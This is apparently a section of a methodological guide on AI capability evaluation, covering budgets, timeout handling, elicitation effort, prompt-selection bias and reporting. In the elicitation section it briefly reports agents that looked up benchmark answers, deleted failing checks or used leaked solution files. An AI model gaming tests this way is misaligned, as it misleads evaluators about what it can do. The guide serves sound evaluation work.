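Suppose the claim is "A small firm can use this agent to find the error in a year's accounts for less than a bookkeeper would charge." The claim includes a price but no deadline, and the firm can wait, so the evaluator should limit how much money the agent can spend. If the firm needed the answer before paying its invoices at five o'clock, the evaluator should limit wall-clock time and count a late answer as a failure.

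Sometimes different time limits support different claims about what a model can do. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. It treats building a quick first model and improving a model step by step as different capabilities, so none of the three is the single correct limit for the whole test.

Tokens are usually the best unit for comparing models over several years, because prices and server speeds change. A limit in money also needs a rule about what to count. Kassianik and colleagues counted tokens and paid lookups in their defensive security test, but not the servers or an analyst's time. Looking up the ownership history of a web address cost $1.29. When they rescored finished runs with a limit of $0.80, every run that included this lookup failed, however few tokens the model had used.

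Whichever unit the evaluator chooses, the other limits should remain as backstops, loose enough that they rarely end a run.

### The success curve

In an invented pilot, an evaluator gives an agent 20 sets of accounts, each with one error, and runs it five times on each. Every run may use up to 16 million total tokens, and the agent knows nothing about the limit. If run $i$ succeeds, the software records $\kappa_i$, the number of tokens used by then. For a budget of $b$ tokens, the success curve is the share of all $N$ runs that succeeded using at most $b$:

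$$S(b)=\frac{\text{number of runs that succeeded with } \kappa_i \le b}{N}$$

McFadyen and colleagues use the same definition for tasks that are simply right or wrong. A run that finds the error after 3 million tokens counts as a success at 4, 8 and 16 million, but not at 1 or 2 million. The evaluator therefore gets the whole curve from one set of 100 runs. Here are the results for two imaginary agents:

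| Budget (tokens) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 31% | 12% |
| 2 million | 45% | 20% |
| 4 million | 52% | 29% |
| 8 million | 54% | 38% |
| 16 million | 54% | 47% |

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of tokens, it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase. Agent A's curve is flat by this rule, but the rule is strict with only 100 runs. One more success between 8 and 16 million tokens would have meant a gain of 3.3 points per tenfold increase, and the curve would have counted as still rising.

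A fair comparison tests both agents over the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, because the gap between them can change with the budget. On these curves, Agent A leads by 23 points at 4 million tokens but by only 7 at 16 million.

### What a flat curve supports

The evaluator can set agent A's limit at 8 million tokens without losing any of the solutions found in the pilot. Whether A could solve more if it kept working depends on how its 46 failed runs ended.

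Suppose that 43 of A's failed attempts ended because A stopped on its own before reaching 8 million tokens, and only three reached the limit. A higher limit could have turned at most those three into successes, for a score of 57%. But the evaluator would still know little about what A could achieve if it kept working, because it rarely did. Prompting A to continue would test this better than giving it a larger budget.

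Suppose instead that 40 of the failed runs continued from 8 million to 16 million tokens and none succeeded. If the runs were independent, the chance of success during that doubling was probably below 7% per run, since $(1-p)^{40}=0.05$ when $p\approx 0.07$. However, the 40 runs might be all five runs on each of eight tasks. If runs on the same task always succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent results, and the same calculation gives 31%. Adding tasks to the pilot would therefore help more than adding runs per task. Even then, the evidence would cover only this one doubling, and a task that needs 50 million tokens would have produced the same failures.

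A curve can also look flat because something else stopped the runs. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can do this. In Kassianik and colleagues' test of attack skills, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% both with and without a $0.80 limit. The original runs already had a $0.75 cap, so they included almost no spending above $0.80. Kassianik and colleagues rightly say that the equal scores are not evidence that the model can't make use of a larger budget.

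### What a rising curve supports

Agent B's score rose 9 points when its token limit last doubled, to 16 million. The results support the claim that it finds the error in about 47% of runs at that limit. They don't show that it can't solve the rest, or that it would reach 56% with 32 million tokens, since the gains could stop at any point. An evaluator who wants to know the most B can do should raise the limit until the score stops rising. If the money runs out first, she should report 47% as a lower bound.

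But for the claim about the firm, there is a natural point at which to stop raising the budget. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million and a bookkeeper charges $60 to find each error. The table shows the most that each increase in B's budget could have cost across the pilot, assuming every unsolved run used all the extra tokens.

| Increase in budget | Runs still unsolved | Highest extra cost | Extra successes | Cost per extra success |
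|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 million | 100 | $200 | 12 | $17 |
| 1 to 2 million | 88 | $176 | 8 | $22 |
| 2 to 4 million | 80 | $320 | 9 | $36 |
| 4 to 8 million | 71 | $568 | 9 | $63 |
| 8 to 16 million | 62 | $992 | 9 | $110 |

The firm should stop at about 4 million tokens and give the unsolved accounts to the bookkeeper, because beyond that point an extra success can cost more than $60. B finds 29% of the errors at that limit. It would find more with more tokens, but 4 million is the right limit for this claim. An auditor looking for a million-dollar fraud would pay $110 for another success, so a claim about her case needs a much higher limit.

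In a 2024 protocol for testing whether models could do dangerous work on their own, METR set the budget for each task to at least twice the cost of the human labour. For these accounts, that minimum would be $120, or 60 million tokens, almost four times the pilot's limit. A budget this large makes sense for a safety test, because an attacker may pay more than the usual price for work that nobody would agree to do.

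### What to tell the model

An agent that knows its limit can plan around it. For example, Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 designed better aircraft when told it had eight hours instead of four, although no run reached either limit.

For the same reason, cutting off long runs afterwards may not give the same result as running the agent with a short limit. An agent that expects to have 16 million tokens might use the first 2 million to index every invoice. If it knew it had only 2 million, it might check the most likely errors first and submit its best guess before the end. An evaluator who cuts off the long run at 2 million tokens would score it as a failure and would not observe the quicker method.

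Kassianik and colleagues told their agents how many paid lookups they could make, but not how much money they could spend. An agent told that it had only $0.80 would have had good reason not to buy a $1.29 lookup. The scores at the $0.80 cap may therefore be lower than the same agents could have achieved if they had been told about it.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) applies this kind of rescoring to time. It takes finished attempts at reasoning problems and counts a correct answer as a failure if it arrived after a lower cap. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, at least one of 17 lower caps kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. This suggests some limits are longer than they need to be. But the highest of the lower caps was more than two and a half hours, so an evaluator can't tell from this result how far she can safely cut.

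To support a claim about a product, the evaluator should tell the agent whatever the product will tell it about its limits. To find out the most an agent can do, she should state the true limit and show how much remains. If she doesn't mention a limit, she can estimate results for many budgets from one set of runs, but she should check at least one of the smaller budgets with new runs in which the agent knows the limit. This check needs many runs. With 100 runs in each condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 14 percentage points either way, or wider if runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome.

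### How much could timeouts have changed the score?

If the evaluator recorded why each run ended, she can calculate how much the timeouts could have mattered. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of runs reached the limit and scored $m$ out of 100 on average. Letting those runs continue could have raised the overall mean by at most

$$f\,(100-m)$$

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) set a five-hour limit on each run in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks such as animating a 3D character or extracting data from financial filings. When a run reached the limit, they stopped it and scored whatever files the agent had produced. These runs made up 3.8% of the total and averaged 20.7 points, while the others averaged 33.2. If every stopped run had scored 100, the overall mean would have risen by about 3 points, from 32.7 to 35.7.

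That is a worst case. If the stopped runs had merely matched the others, the mean would have risen by half a point. Even half a point may be an overestimate, because agents reached the limit about twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. Within each of the three difficulty levels, the stopped runs scored 6 to 9 points lower than the others, compared with 12.5 points lower overall.

The timeouts hardly affect the overall mean, but they leave real doubt about how rare success is on the hardest tasks. On those tasks, 6.4% of runs reached the limit and averaged 1.3 points, while the others averaged 7.0. Perfect scores for the stopped runs would have almost doubled the mean, from 6.6 to 13.0. The agents fully completed fewer than 1% of these tasks on average, but the figure could have been about 7% if all the stopped runs had succeeded.

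Runs that reach the limit can also leave a ranking in doubt. The scaffold Claude Code averaged 39.3 points across all the models tested with it, just behind the 40.1 for ALE-Claw, a simple scaffold that Sun and colleagues built. Claude Code reached the limit in 4.5% of runs. If those runs had all earned perfect scores, its average would have been 42.8, ahead of ALE-Claw. The two scaffolds ran different sets of models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the scaffolds themselves, but the same calculation works for any two averages.

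The bound assumes that a longer limit would not have changed the other 96.2% of runs. That may be false if the agents know the limit. For the aircraft designs, no run reached the limit, so the bound would have been zero, yet changing the stated limit changed the score. A low rate of timeouts means that the software rarely interrupted the agents, but the limit may still have affected how they worked.

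### Failure, missing data or a separate outcome

An evaluator can count a timeout as a failure, exclude it as missing data, or report it as a separate outcome. Suppose agent B failed 53 runs. In 41 of them it reached the limit of 16 million tokens, and in the other 12 it stopped by itself without the right answer, twice before 1 million tokens.

| Treatment of runs that reached the limit | Score with 1 million tokens | Score with 16 million tokens |
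|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 of 100, or 12% | 47 of 100, or 47% |
| Missing data | 12 of 14, or 86% | 47 of 59, or 80% |
| Separate outcome | 12% solved, 2% unsolved, 86% reached the limit | 47% solved, 12% unsolved, 41% reached the limit |

If timed-out runs are left out, B scores higher with the smaller budget, because the tight limit removes most of the runs in which it was doing poorly. An evaluator should therefore never treat runs that reached her own limit as missing data.

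Runs that hit the limit should count as failures when the limit is part of the claim. If a firm will pay for only 4 million tokens, a run that needs 5 million has failed. When the limit was only a practical choice, these runs should be a separate outcome, because the evaluator doesn't know how they would have ended. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) sorts runs on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. Most failures of the weakest agents were timeouts. A single score would have hidden this, though those agents might still have failed with more time.

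A run can also time out and succeed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that received a grade passed, because the agent had already done what the task required. *TML-Bench* would record such a run as a timeout even if the agent had left a file to submit. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a test of hardware design, keeps a timed-out run if it left work that can be scored, and also reports the timeout. The simplest solution is to record the score and why the run ended in separate columns. Timed-out runs that left nothing to score should count as zeros in the average. Otherwise an agent that leaves nothing can get a better average than one that leaves a poor attempt.

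Infrastructure faults need a different rule, since a server outage isn't evidence of the model's ability. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes runs in which an outage or crash prevented a valid result, but counts the agent's own timeouts as failures. Kassianik and colleagues instead counted provider faults as failures. These faults affected six of MiniMax M3's 117 runs. It scored 76.5% on the attack tasks, and would have scored about 81% without those six runs. As they say, their figure measures the model and its provider together. A customer of that provider needs to know this combined figure, but the higher one is better evidence of what the model can do.

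Excluding faulty runs is safe only if they are few or unrelated to difficulty. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of its runs because of faults. With that share excluded, a 50% success rate among the remaining runs would mean the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%. Faults are also more likely to hit long runs. If each hour carries a 5% chance of a fault, a one-hour run finishes 95% of the time and a ten-hour run only 60% of the time. Hard tasks tend to produce long runs, so excluding faulty runs will make the success rate too high. Rerunning each task until it has its planned number of fault-free runs removes much of this bias.

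### Settings that distort the result

A short timeout on individual commands can ruin a run without appearing in the record of why the run ended. Suppose an agent has three hours and needs to train a small model for 20 minutes, but the software stops any command after five minutes. The agent tries three times, decides that the training can't be done, and stops with two hours left. The record will show that the agent stopped on its own. An evaluator should log every command that times out and look for runs in which the agent gave up soon afterwards.

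A time limit on each call to the model is less risky if it is long enough that only faulty calls reach it. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any call that lasted 90 minutes and reran every affected run. They allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, which take about five minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second, so a call that lasted 90 minutes had almost certainly stalled.

Selective reruns are much riskier. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, gives a wrong answer in 30% and times out in 40%. If the evaluator reruns each timed-out run once and keeps the new result, the expected score rises to 42%, since 30% of the reruns succeed. The score rises because the model got a second chance on runs that were going badly, not because the model improved. If a rival model doesn't get the same chance, the comparison is invalid. An evaluator who needs more data should rerun everything. METR's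 protocol does this when the confidence interval includes a safety threshold, and it corrects for having looked at the results before deciding to continue.

The same time limit can also allow one model more work than another, because providers serve models at different speeds. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gave every model 250 steps and two hours per task, with no separate limit on total output tokens. An agent can use all 250 steps only if they take less than 29 seconds each on average. A fast model may run out of steps, while a slow one runs out of time. If time isn't part of the claim, the evaluator should set a token budget and a time limit long enough for the slowest model to use all of it, including time spent waiting for tools.

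The evaluator's own computers can also use up the time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that slow responses and repeated requests to the model left agents less time to work on Terminal-Bench 2. Tasks run at the same time also shared the network, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed. Removing the time and memory limits together raised scores by 5 to 10 points. The gain may not be due to time alone, but most of it came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits and that agents solved reliably without them.

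It therefore helps to count timeouts for each task. If one task accounts for many of them, the evaluator should rerun it for every model with a much longer limit. Sometimes a longer limit won't help because the task itself is broken. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during grading with two scaffolds and at every level of reasoning effort, and they timed out again when rerun with a one-hour limit. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks from the phone simulation Gaia2 that timed out on every run, whatever the agent did, because the grader waited for events that the software never triggered. An evaluator should repair such tasks or remove them for all models.

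Limits copied from older tests can become too small as models improve. The first scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. Evaluators later raised this to 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the newer models kept scoring higher with budgets of up to 10 million. They borrowed their cap on reasoning tokens per call from Humanity's Last Exam, and it may also be wrong for software repairs. When a new model arrives, an evaluator can first check what share of its failed runs reached each limit. If many runs reached a limit, that limit needs a new pilot.

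### What to report

For agent B, a short report might read:

> We gave agent B 20 sets of accounts and ran it five times on each, with up to 16 million total tokens per run. We did not tell it about the limit. It found the error within 1 million tokens in 12% of runs, within 4 million in 29%, and within 16 million in 47%. It reached the limit in 41 runs and stopped on its own without the right answer in 12. There were no infrastructure faults. The success rate was still rising at 16 million tokens, so these results don't show the most agent B can do.

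A firm that will pay for 4 million tokens can use the 29% figure from this report, and a safety evaluator can see that she needs a larger budget. The full report should also include the other limits, the prices and server speeds, any reruns and the reasons for them, and the per-task results. The firm needs the per-task results because rerunning B helps only with accounts that B solves some of the time.

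## How should an evaluator choose prompts, tools and scaffolds?

The claim a test is meant to support determines both its budget and how hard the evaluator should search for good prompts, tools and scaffolds. A bookkeeper who types a question into a chat window makes almost no effort to elicit better answers, while a criminal group might spend months on it. So the evaluator first has to decide whose use of the model the test is meant to represent.

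### Four kinds of user

The claims in this table are invented, and they all concern the ledger model.

| The test stands for | Claim | Prompts | Tools and scaffold | Score to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | "A bookkeeper can find the error by asking the chatbot" | A sample of what bookkeepers really type | Whatever the chat product includes | The average over those prompts |
| A skilled developer | "A software firm can build a ledger-checker on this model" | The best that a few weeks' work turns up | Anything the firm could build and afford to run | The chosen set-up's score on new ledgers |
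| A well-funded attacker | "A criminal group can use it to write fake invoices that pass an audit" | The best that months of work turn up, jailbreaks included | Specialist software, and fine-tuning if the group can get the parameters | The chosen set-up's score on new cases |
| The best anyone could do | "This is the most the model can do" | Anything that might help | Anything that might help | The highest score on new cases, as a lower bound |

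The difference between the rows can be as large as the difference between two models. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

To represent an ordinary user, the evaluator has to avoid improving the prompt. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of UK AISI warn that test questions often sound like exam questions rather than something the person would ask. For example, a layperson's question might contain a common misconception. If the evaluator corrects it, she has done some of the layperson's elicitation for him.

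An attacker's access to the model matters as much as his skill. METR (2024) includes the case of someone who steals a model's parameters and fine-tunes it for a harmful task. A test of what this person could do should include fine-tuning and leave out the product's content filters, since he would not be running them. A test of what someone could do with only the public chat window should keep the filters on, since he would have to get past them.

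Ideally, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would repeat the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools that user could get. In practice, they do it once, with as many promising techniques as possible. They argue that this estimates what highly skilled people could achieve, and that tools now limited to experts may soon appear in ordinary chat products. They also call it a compromise, because the result can greatly overstate what a layperson could do today. A simple remedy is to run the same tasks once more in a plain chat window with ordinary wording, which requires no further search for techniques.

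Evaluators cannot fully reach the last row of the table, however much work they do. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, points out that a determined user can always put more resources into improving a prompt, so the risk that testers demonstrate is only a lower bound on the true risk. Evaluators therefore need a way to decide when to stop searching.

### METR's procedure

METR's answer is to ask whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. This question comes from METR's 2024 protocol for safety tests. METR published it with guidelines on elicitation and called the whole package version 0.1, a working draft. In July 2026, NAAIMES still referred evaluators of agents to the protocol. It has roughly these steps:

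1. Set aside the test tasks, and use other tasks for development.
2. Improve the prompt, the scaffold and, where possible, the model itself through fine-tuning, using only the development tasks.
3. Run the test tasks.
4. Read every run that fell short of full marks and work out why.
5. Separate the failures that someone could easily fix, which METR calls spurious, from those that reflect the model's limits.
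6. Correct for the spurious failures, and check that the pattern of results makes sense.

Step 2 matters because developers usually train models to be helpful assistants, not to work alone for a long time on a large budget. METR expects such a model to do very badly on long tasks without elicitation. A developer who wanted a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could therefore get one by skipping this step, even without knowing what the tasks were.

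In a hypothetical test, an agent solves 14 of 40 ledgers, or 35%. The evaluator reads the 26 failures. In four, the agent named the right entry, but the grader rejected its number format. In six, the scaffold showed the agent only the first 500 lines of the file. In the other 16, the agent had everything it needed but chose the wrong invoice.

The four misgraded runs were successes, so the score rises to 18 of 40, or 45%. The six runs with a cut-off file might have succeeded or failed. Counting them all as successes would give 60%, which is probably too high, so the evaluator should repair the scaffold and rerun the tasks. If three of the six then succeed, the score is 21 of 40, or about 53%. METR's *Resources* warns that the score will be too high if the evaluator treats real failures as spurious, and too low if she treats spurious ones as real or if an easily fixed weakness never shows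 up as a specific failure.

Because METR's procedure corrects failures on the test tasks, the evaluator can tune the agent to those tasks. Letting the agent read the whole file is safe, since she would have made that repair whichever ledger the fault appeared in. But if she notices that several wrong answers involved refunds and adds "check the refunds" to the prompt, she is using what she learned from the test. She can still try the idea on the development ledgers, but then she needs new test ledgers to measure the result.

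Reading only the failures also biases the score upwards, because some successes may be spurious too. NAAIMES mention agents that looked up benchmark answers online, removed the checks they were failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. An evaluator who reads the 26 failures should also read at least some of the 14 successes.

For step 6, METR expects success rates to approach 100% as tasks get easier. It gives an invented example of an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes and on 20% of tasks that take 64 to 256 hours. METR says to assume that the overall score is misleading in such a case. An agent that can sometimes do a month's work should rarely fail at ten minutes' work, so something other than a lack of ability is probably causing the failures on short tasks.

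METR designed the procedure for a small team working for about a month. If a developer's own team can't improve a model's performance much in that time, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make the improvement easy.

### Treating elicitation as an experiment

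METR's procedure focuses on finding what holds a model back. UK AISI's protocol adds advice on how to tell whether a proposed improvement works. Researchers following it choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a pilot.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that a notes file would help the ledger agent. The baseline is the same agent without the file. She decides in advance to compare average success over five runs on each development ledger, so that she can't later switch to whichever comparison looks best. She then runs a pilot on three ledgers and finds that the agent never opens the notes file because the prompt gives the wrong file name. UK AISI calls for detecting and fixing such "egregious failures". Without the pilot, she might have concluded that notes don't help.

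If notes really don't help, UK AISI wants her to report that too, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Negative results also help outside readers interpret the successes, because a five-point improvement means less if the team tried thirty ideas and only one worked than if it tried only one.

The protocol also warns against leakage between the development and test data, which can happen even if no ledger appears in both sets. If the development set has a firm's January ledger and the test set has its February one, a prompt may work because it suits that firm's suppliers. The evaluator should put all of a firm's ledgers in the same set. Gal recommends the same for related questions in general. The sets can also differ in ways nobody intended. If the development ledgers come from shops and the test ledgers from hospitals, the score may fall because hospital ledgers are harder, even if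 the prompt isn't overfitted.

Based on UK AISI's protocol, NAAIMES suggest using two to five items for trying things out by hand, roughly 70–80% of the items for tuning, and roughly 20–30% for the final evaluation. On a small benchmark, this split leaves too few items for the final evaluation. A benchmark of 50 ledgers might leave 12, and if the model solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 28 percentage points either way. NAAIMES also say that the absolute number of items in each set matters more than the percentages. When a benchmark is small, it's often better to develop the prompts, tools and scaffold on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final evaluation.

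### How the best of ten prompts misleads

Another invented example shows why the final tasks have to be separate. An evaluator writes ten prompts for the ledger model and tries each one once on the same 40 development ledgers. With these prompts, the model finds the error in 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 and 26 of the ledgers. She picks the prompt that scored 26, or 65%, and runs it on 100 new ledgers, where the model finds the error in 53.

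Nothing went wrong between the two tests. If all ten prompts had a 50% chance of succeeding on each ledger, their scores would typically differ from the average of 20 by about three ledgers, which is roughly what she saw. A prompt's score depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, so the highest-scoring prompt was probably lucky. Only its real advantage, if it has one, carries over to new ledgers.

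The size of the effect depends on the number of prompts $k$ and the number of tasks $n$. If every prompt has the same true success rate $p$ and their luck is independent, the best score is on average about

$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is about 1.54 for ten prompts and 2.51 for a hundred. For prompts with a true rate of 50%, the winner's average score would be:

| Prompts tried | 40 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
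|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% | 56% |

In practice the effect is often smaller, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that every prompt gets the same result on them. But an evaluator who uses software to generate hundreds of prompts and then tests them on a few dozen tasks should expect a large drop.

Running all ten prompts on the 100 new ledgers and reporting the best result would not help, because that would repeat the selection on a different set. The same is true if she is disappointed by the 53%, tries the runner-up, and keeps the better score. Gal notes that contestants can overfit to a hidden test set even if they learn only whether each new entry did better than the last, which is why contest organisers often keep another set for the final ranking.

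A reader can't detect this kind of selection by looking at the winning prompt. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) searched for a good and a bad prompt for GPT-4.1 on ten planning tasks. The model solved 30% of the tasks when told to act as a planner, reason step by step, and follow an example of the answer format. It solved 80% when told to narrate the agent's actions as a story and summarise the plan at the end.

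It isn't clear that the story prompt is better. If every wording had a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tasks, about one in 20 wordings would score 80% or more, and three or four would score 30% or less. Silver's experiment is therefore better evidence for his warning about selection than for any conclusion about storytelling.

One of Silver's remedies, suggested by Nishanth Kumar, is to have a language model paraphrase the chosen prompt and to report the results for the paraphrases too. If the ledger prompt scores 53% and five paraphrases average 51%, the result doesn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. If the paraphrases average 30% on the same new ledgers, an ordinary user who words the request differently should expect something nearer 30%. The 53% may still be the relevant figure for an attacker, who can copy the exact wording once someone has published it.

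An attacker who can see whether he has broken into a system does benefit from trying many prompts on the real task, because he can try ten on the same target until one works. To measure what he could achieve, the evaluator should try all ten prompts on every test target and report on how many targets at least one prompt worked. This score is legitimate as long as she describes it as the result of ten attempts, not as the success rate of a single prompt.

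### One shared prompt, or one for each model?

An evaluator comparing several models can give them all the same prompt or look for a good prompt for each one. Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced HELM, a benchmarking framework, in 2022 in response to the lack of a common procedure. They reported that earlier evaluations had covered, on average, only 17.9% of HELM's core tests for each model, and that some prominent models had no test in common. When all models are given the same tests under standard conditions, readers can compare the scores directly, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt. A shared prompt also resembles what happens when a firm replaces one model with another without changing its software.

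Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability supports using separate prompts for different models, because it requires success only under *some* set of conditions, which need not be the same for each model. If a shared prompt suits one model but not another, the scores show how well each model works with that prompt but are poor evidence about which model can do more. Some conditions have to differ anyway, since different models often have different tokenizers.

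In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks of mathematics, science and medicine. They compared HELM's usual prompt, which did not ask for worked reasoning, with four alternatives. Two of the alternatives used software to search for good examples or instructions for each model. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks.

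| Model | HELM's usual prompt | Shared prompt that asks for reasoning | Model's best method of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

Scores rose by about six points on average when each model used its best method. But nearly all of that gain came from a shared prompt that asked every model to reason, and searching for model-specific prompts added almost nothing more. The ranking of the six models by average score is the same in all three columns.

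On individual benchmarks, the choice of prompt made more difference, and the rankings changed on five of the seven. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from a patient's notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's usual prompt. With each model's best method, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. That lead is too small to mean anything, but the fact that a 13-point gap disappeared is good evidence that the usual prompt had lowered Claude's score. o3 Mini was the only one of the six models that reasoned without being asked, so using the same prompt for all of them put the other five at a disadvantage.

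The best-method scores are inflated because Aali and colleagues used the test scores to pick each model's best method, although the search software never saw the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini's best score was 78.4%, while its other four scores were between 76.1% and 77.1%. The inflation is probably small, since there were only five methods and most of the tests had hundreds of questions.

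All six models are from 2024 or 2025, and the instruction to reason probably matters less for current models. The scaffold may matter more for current agents, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

Giving each model its own prompt is fair only if the evaluator puts equal effort into finding each prompt. If she tries a hundred prompts on one model and five on another, the first is more likely to end up with a good prompt, even if she then tests both models on new tasks. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that they had to optimise each model separately, because some responded especially well to worked examples and others were sensitive to the temperature setting. They also spend more time on a model if early tests suggest that it could beat the previous best. This makes sense when looking for dangerous capabilities, but in a ranking it would tend to widen the leader's advantage. For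 a ranking, the evaluator should give every model the same development tasks, number of candidate prompts, budget and hours.

Reporting both kinds of score is useful because different readers need different ones. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Shared prompt | Own best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 62% | 64% |
| Model Q | 51% | 70% |

A firm that wants to switch models without rewriting its software should choose P if its prompt is like the shared one. A developer who plans to spend weeks on the prompt should choose Q. Both can also see from the 19-point difference between Q's two scores, which a single column would have hidden, that Q is sensitive to how people use it.

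If P's developer wrote the shared prompt, P may score higher for that reason. The evaluator can choose the prompt that works best on average across all the models on the development tasks, or use several shared prompts and report the range of scores. If she can run only one kind of test, she should use separate prompts, with an equal amount of search for each model, to support a claim about what the models can do, and a shared prompt to support a claim about how they will perform with a prompt that is already fixed.

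### What another team needs to know

Another team needs much more than the final prompt to repeat a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The list below draws mainly on NAAIMES and can serve as a minimum of what to report.

| What to record | Why another team needs it |
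|---|---|
| Whose use the test stands for | To judge whether the amount of elicitation was right |
| The exact model version and the provider | Providers may run the same model at lower precision or with a shorter context |
| The full prompts, tools, scaffold code and settings | To rebuild the conditions |
| Whether filters and other safeguards were on, and any jailbreaks | To separate refusals from failures |
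| How the evaluator divided the tasks, and why | To check for leakage |
| Every set-up she tried, including those she dropped | To estimate how much luck went into the choice |
| The number of runs, and the rule for combining them | To avoid comparing an average with a best-of-five |
| Full logs, with labels for debugging, tuning and final runs | To find faults, and to check that the final runs really came last |

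Evaluators need these records even when they set the temperature to zero. NAAIMES note that a model's answers can still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests together. METR also found that a temperature of zero seemed to make its agents perform worse.

Records compiled after an evaluation can still mislead, because the evaluator may leave out attempts that went badly. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, therefore proposes pre-registration, a practice borrowed from medicine and psychology. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluator files her plan in an archive that date-stamps it. At the end of the sixth, she files the final report alongside the plan and explains every departure from it.

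The evaluator can't register a prompt she hasn't found yet, but she can register how she will search for one. In the ledger example, she would register a plan to try ten prompts once each on 40 development ledgers, choose the one with the highest score, and run only that one on 100 new ledgers. *PREP-Eval* allows plans with several dated versions, so she can file the exact prompt with a second date stamp after she chooses it and before she opens the new ledgers. A reader can then see that the 53% was not the best of several final results.

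Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to pre-registration. The first is that it takes too much work at the start. They reply that most of this work has to happen at some point, and that doing it early can reveal problems such as having too few tasks for the analysis. The second is that it prevents exploration. They reply that evaluators may depart from the plan as much as they like, provided they say so.

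They concede that the protocol doesn't suit very short timelines, purely exploratory work or routine tests. The first of these is a problem for safety tests, which often have to finish before a model's release. But much of the plan doesn't depend on the model. NAAIMES describe pre-registration as approving the experiments, and even drafts of the report, before the team starts working with the model, so that planning doesn't use up testing time.

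Carro and colleagues cite evidence that pre-registration reduces selective reporting in other sciences. They apply the protocol to five existing AI studies and one imaginary case, which shows how to use it but doesn't test whether it makes AI evaluations more accurate. Pre-registration also can't make up for weak elicitation. An evaluator could register a plan to try one poor prompt, follow it exactly, and report a score far below what the model can do, so someone still has to read the model's failed attempts.

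Publishing everything may also be unwise, because a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous in a public archive, and test tasks lose their value once developers can train on them. *PREP-Eval* lets evaluators register their plan privately or share it only with a trusted third party, who can later confirm that the final test followed it.

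## What must be shown before saying that a model cannot do something?

An evaluator can show that a model can do a task by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds reliably, but to show that it can't, she has to justify the claim for every set of conditions it covers, including those she never tried. The ledger model showed that it could find the error by doing so in 19 of 20 runs with a code tool, and no number of later failures in a chat window would change that. Its 19 failures without written working or tools showed only how it performs without them.

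A model's successes must be real, not copied from an answer key or remembered from training. An evaluator can list these other explanations and check them one at a time. Showing that a model can't do something is harder, because no evaluator can list every prompt and scaffold that somebody might think of next year.

Failure on a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with the ability would probably have shown it. Suppose a team thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and its methods would reveal the ability 80% of the time if the model had it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 17%. If a second team with equally reliable methods also finds nothing, and its misses are independent of the first team's, the chance falls to about 4%. But if both teams use a scaffold that stops every command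 after five minutes, the second failure adds very little evidence, because a time limit that hid the ability in the first test would also hide it in the second.

An evaluator can therefore strengthen a denial by ruling out the other reasons for failure:

| What she finds | What it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| The success curve is flat, and the model kept working as the budget grew | The budget was too small |
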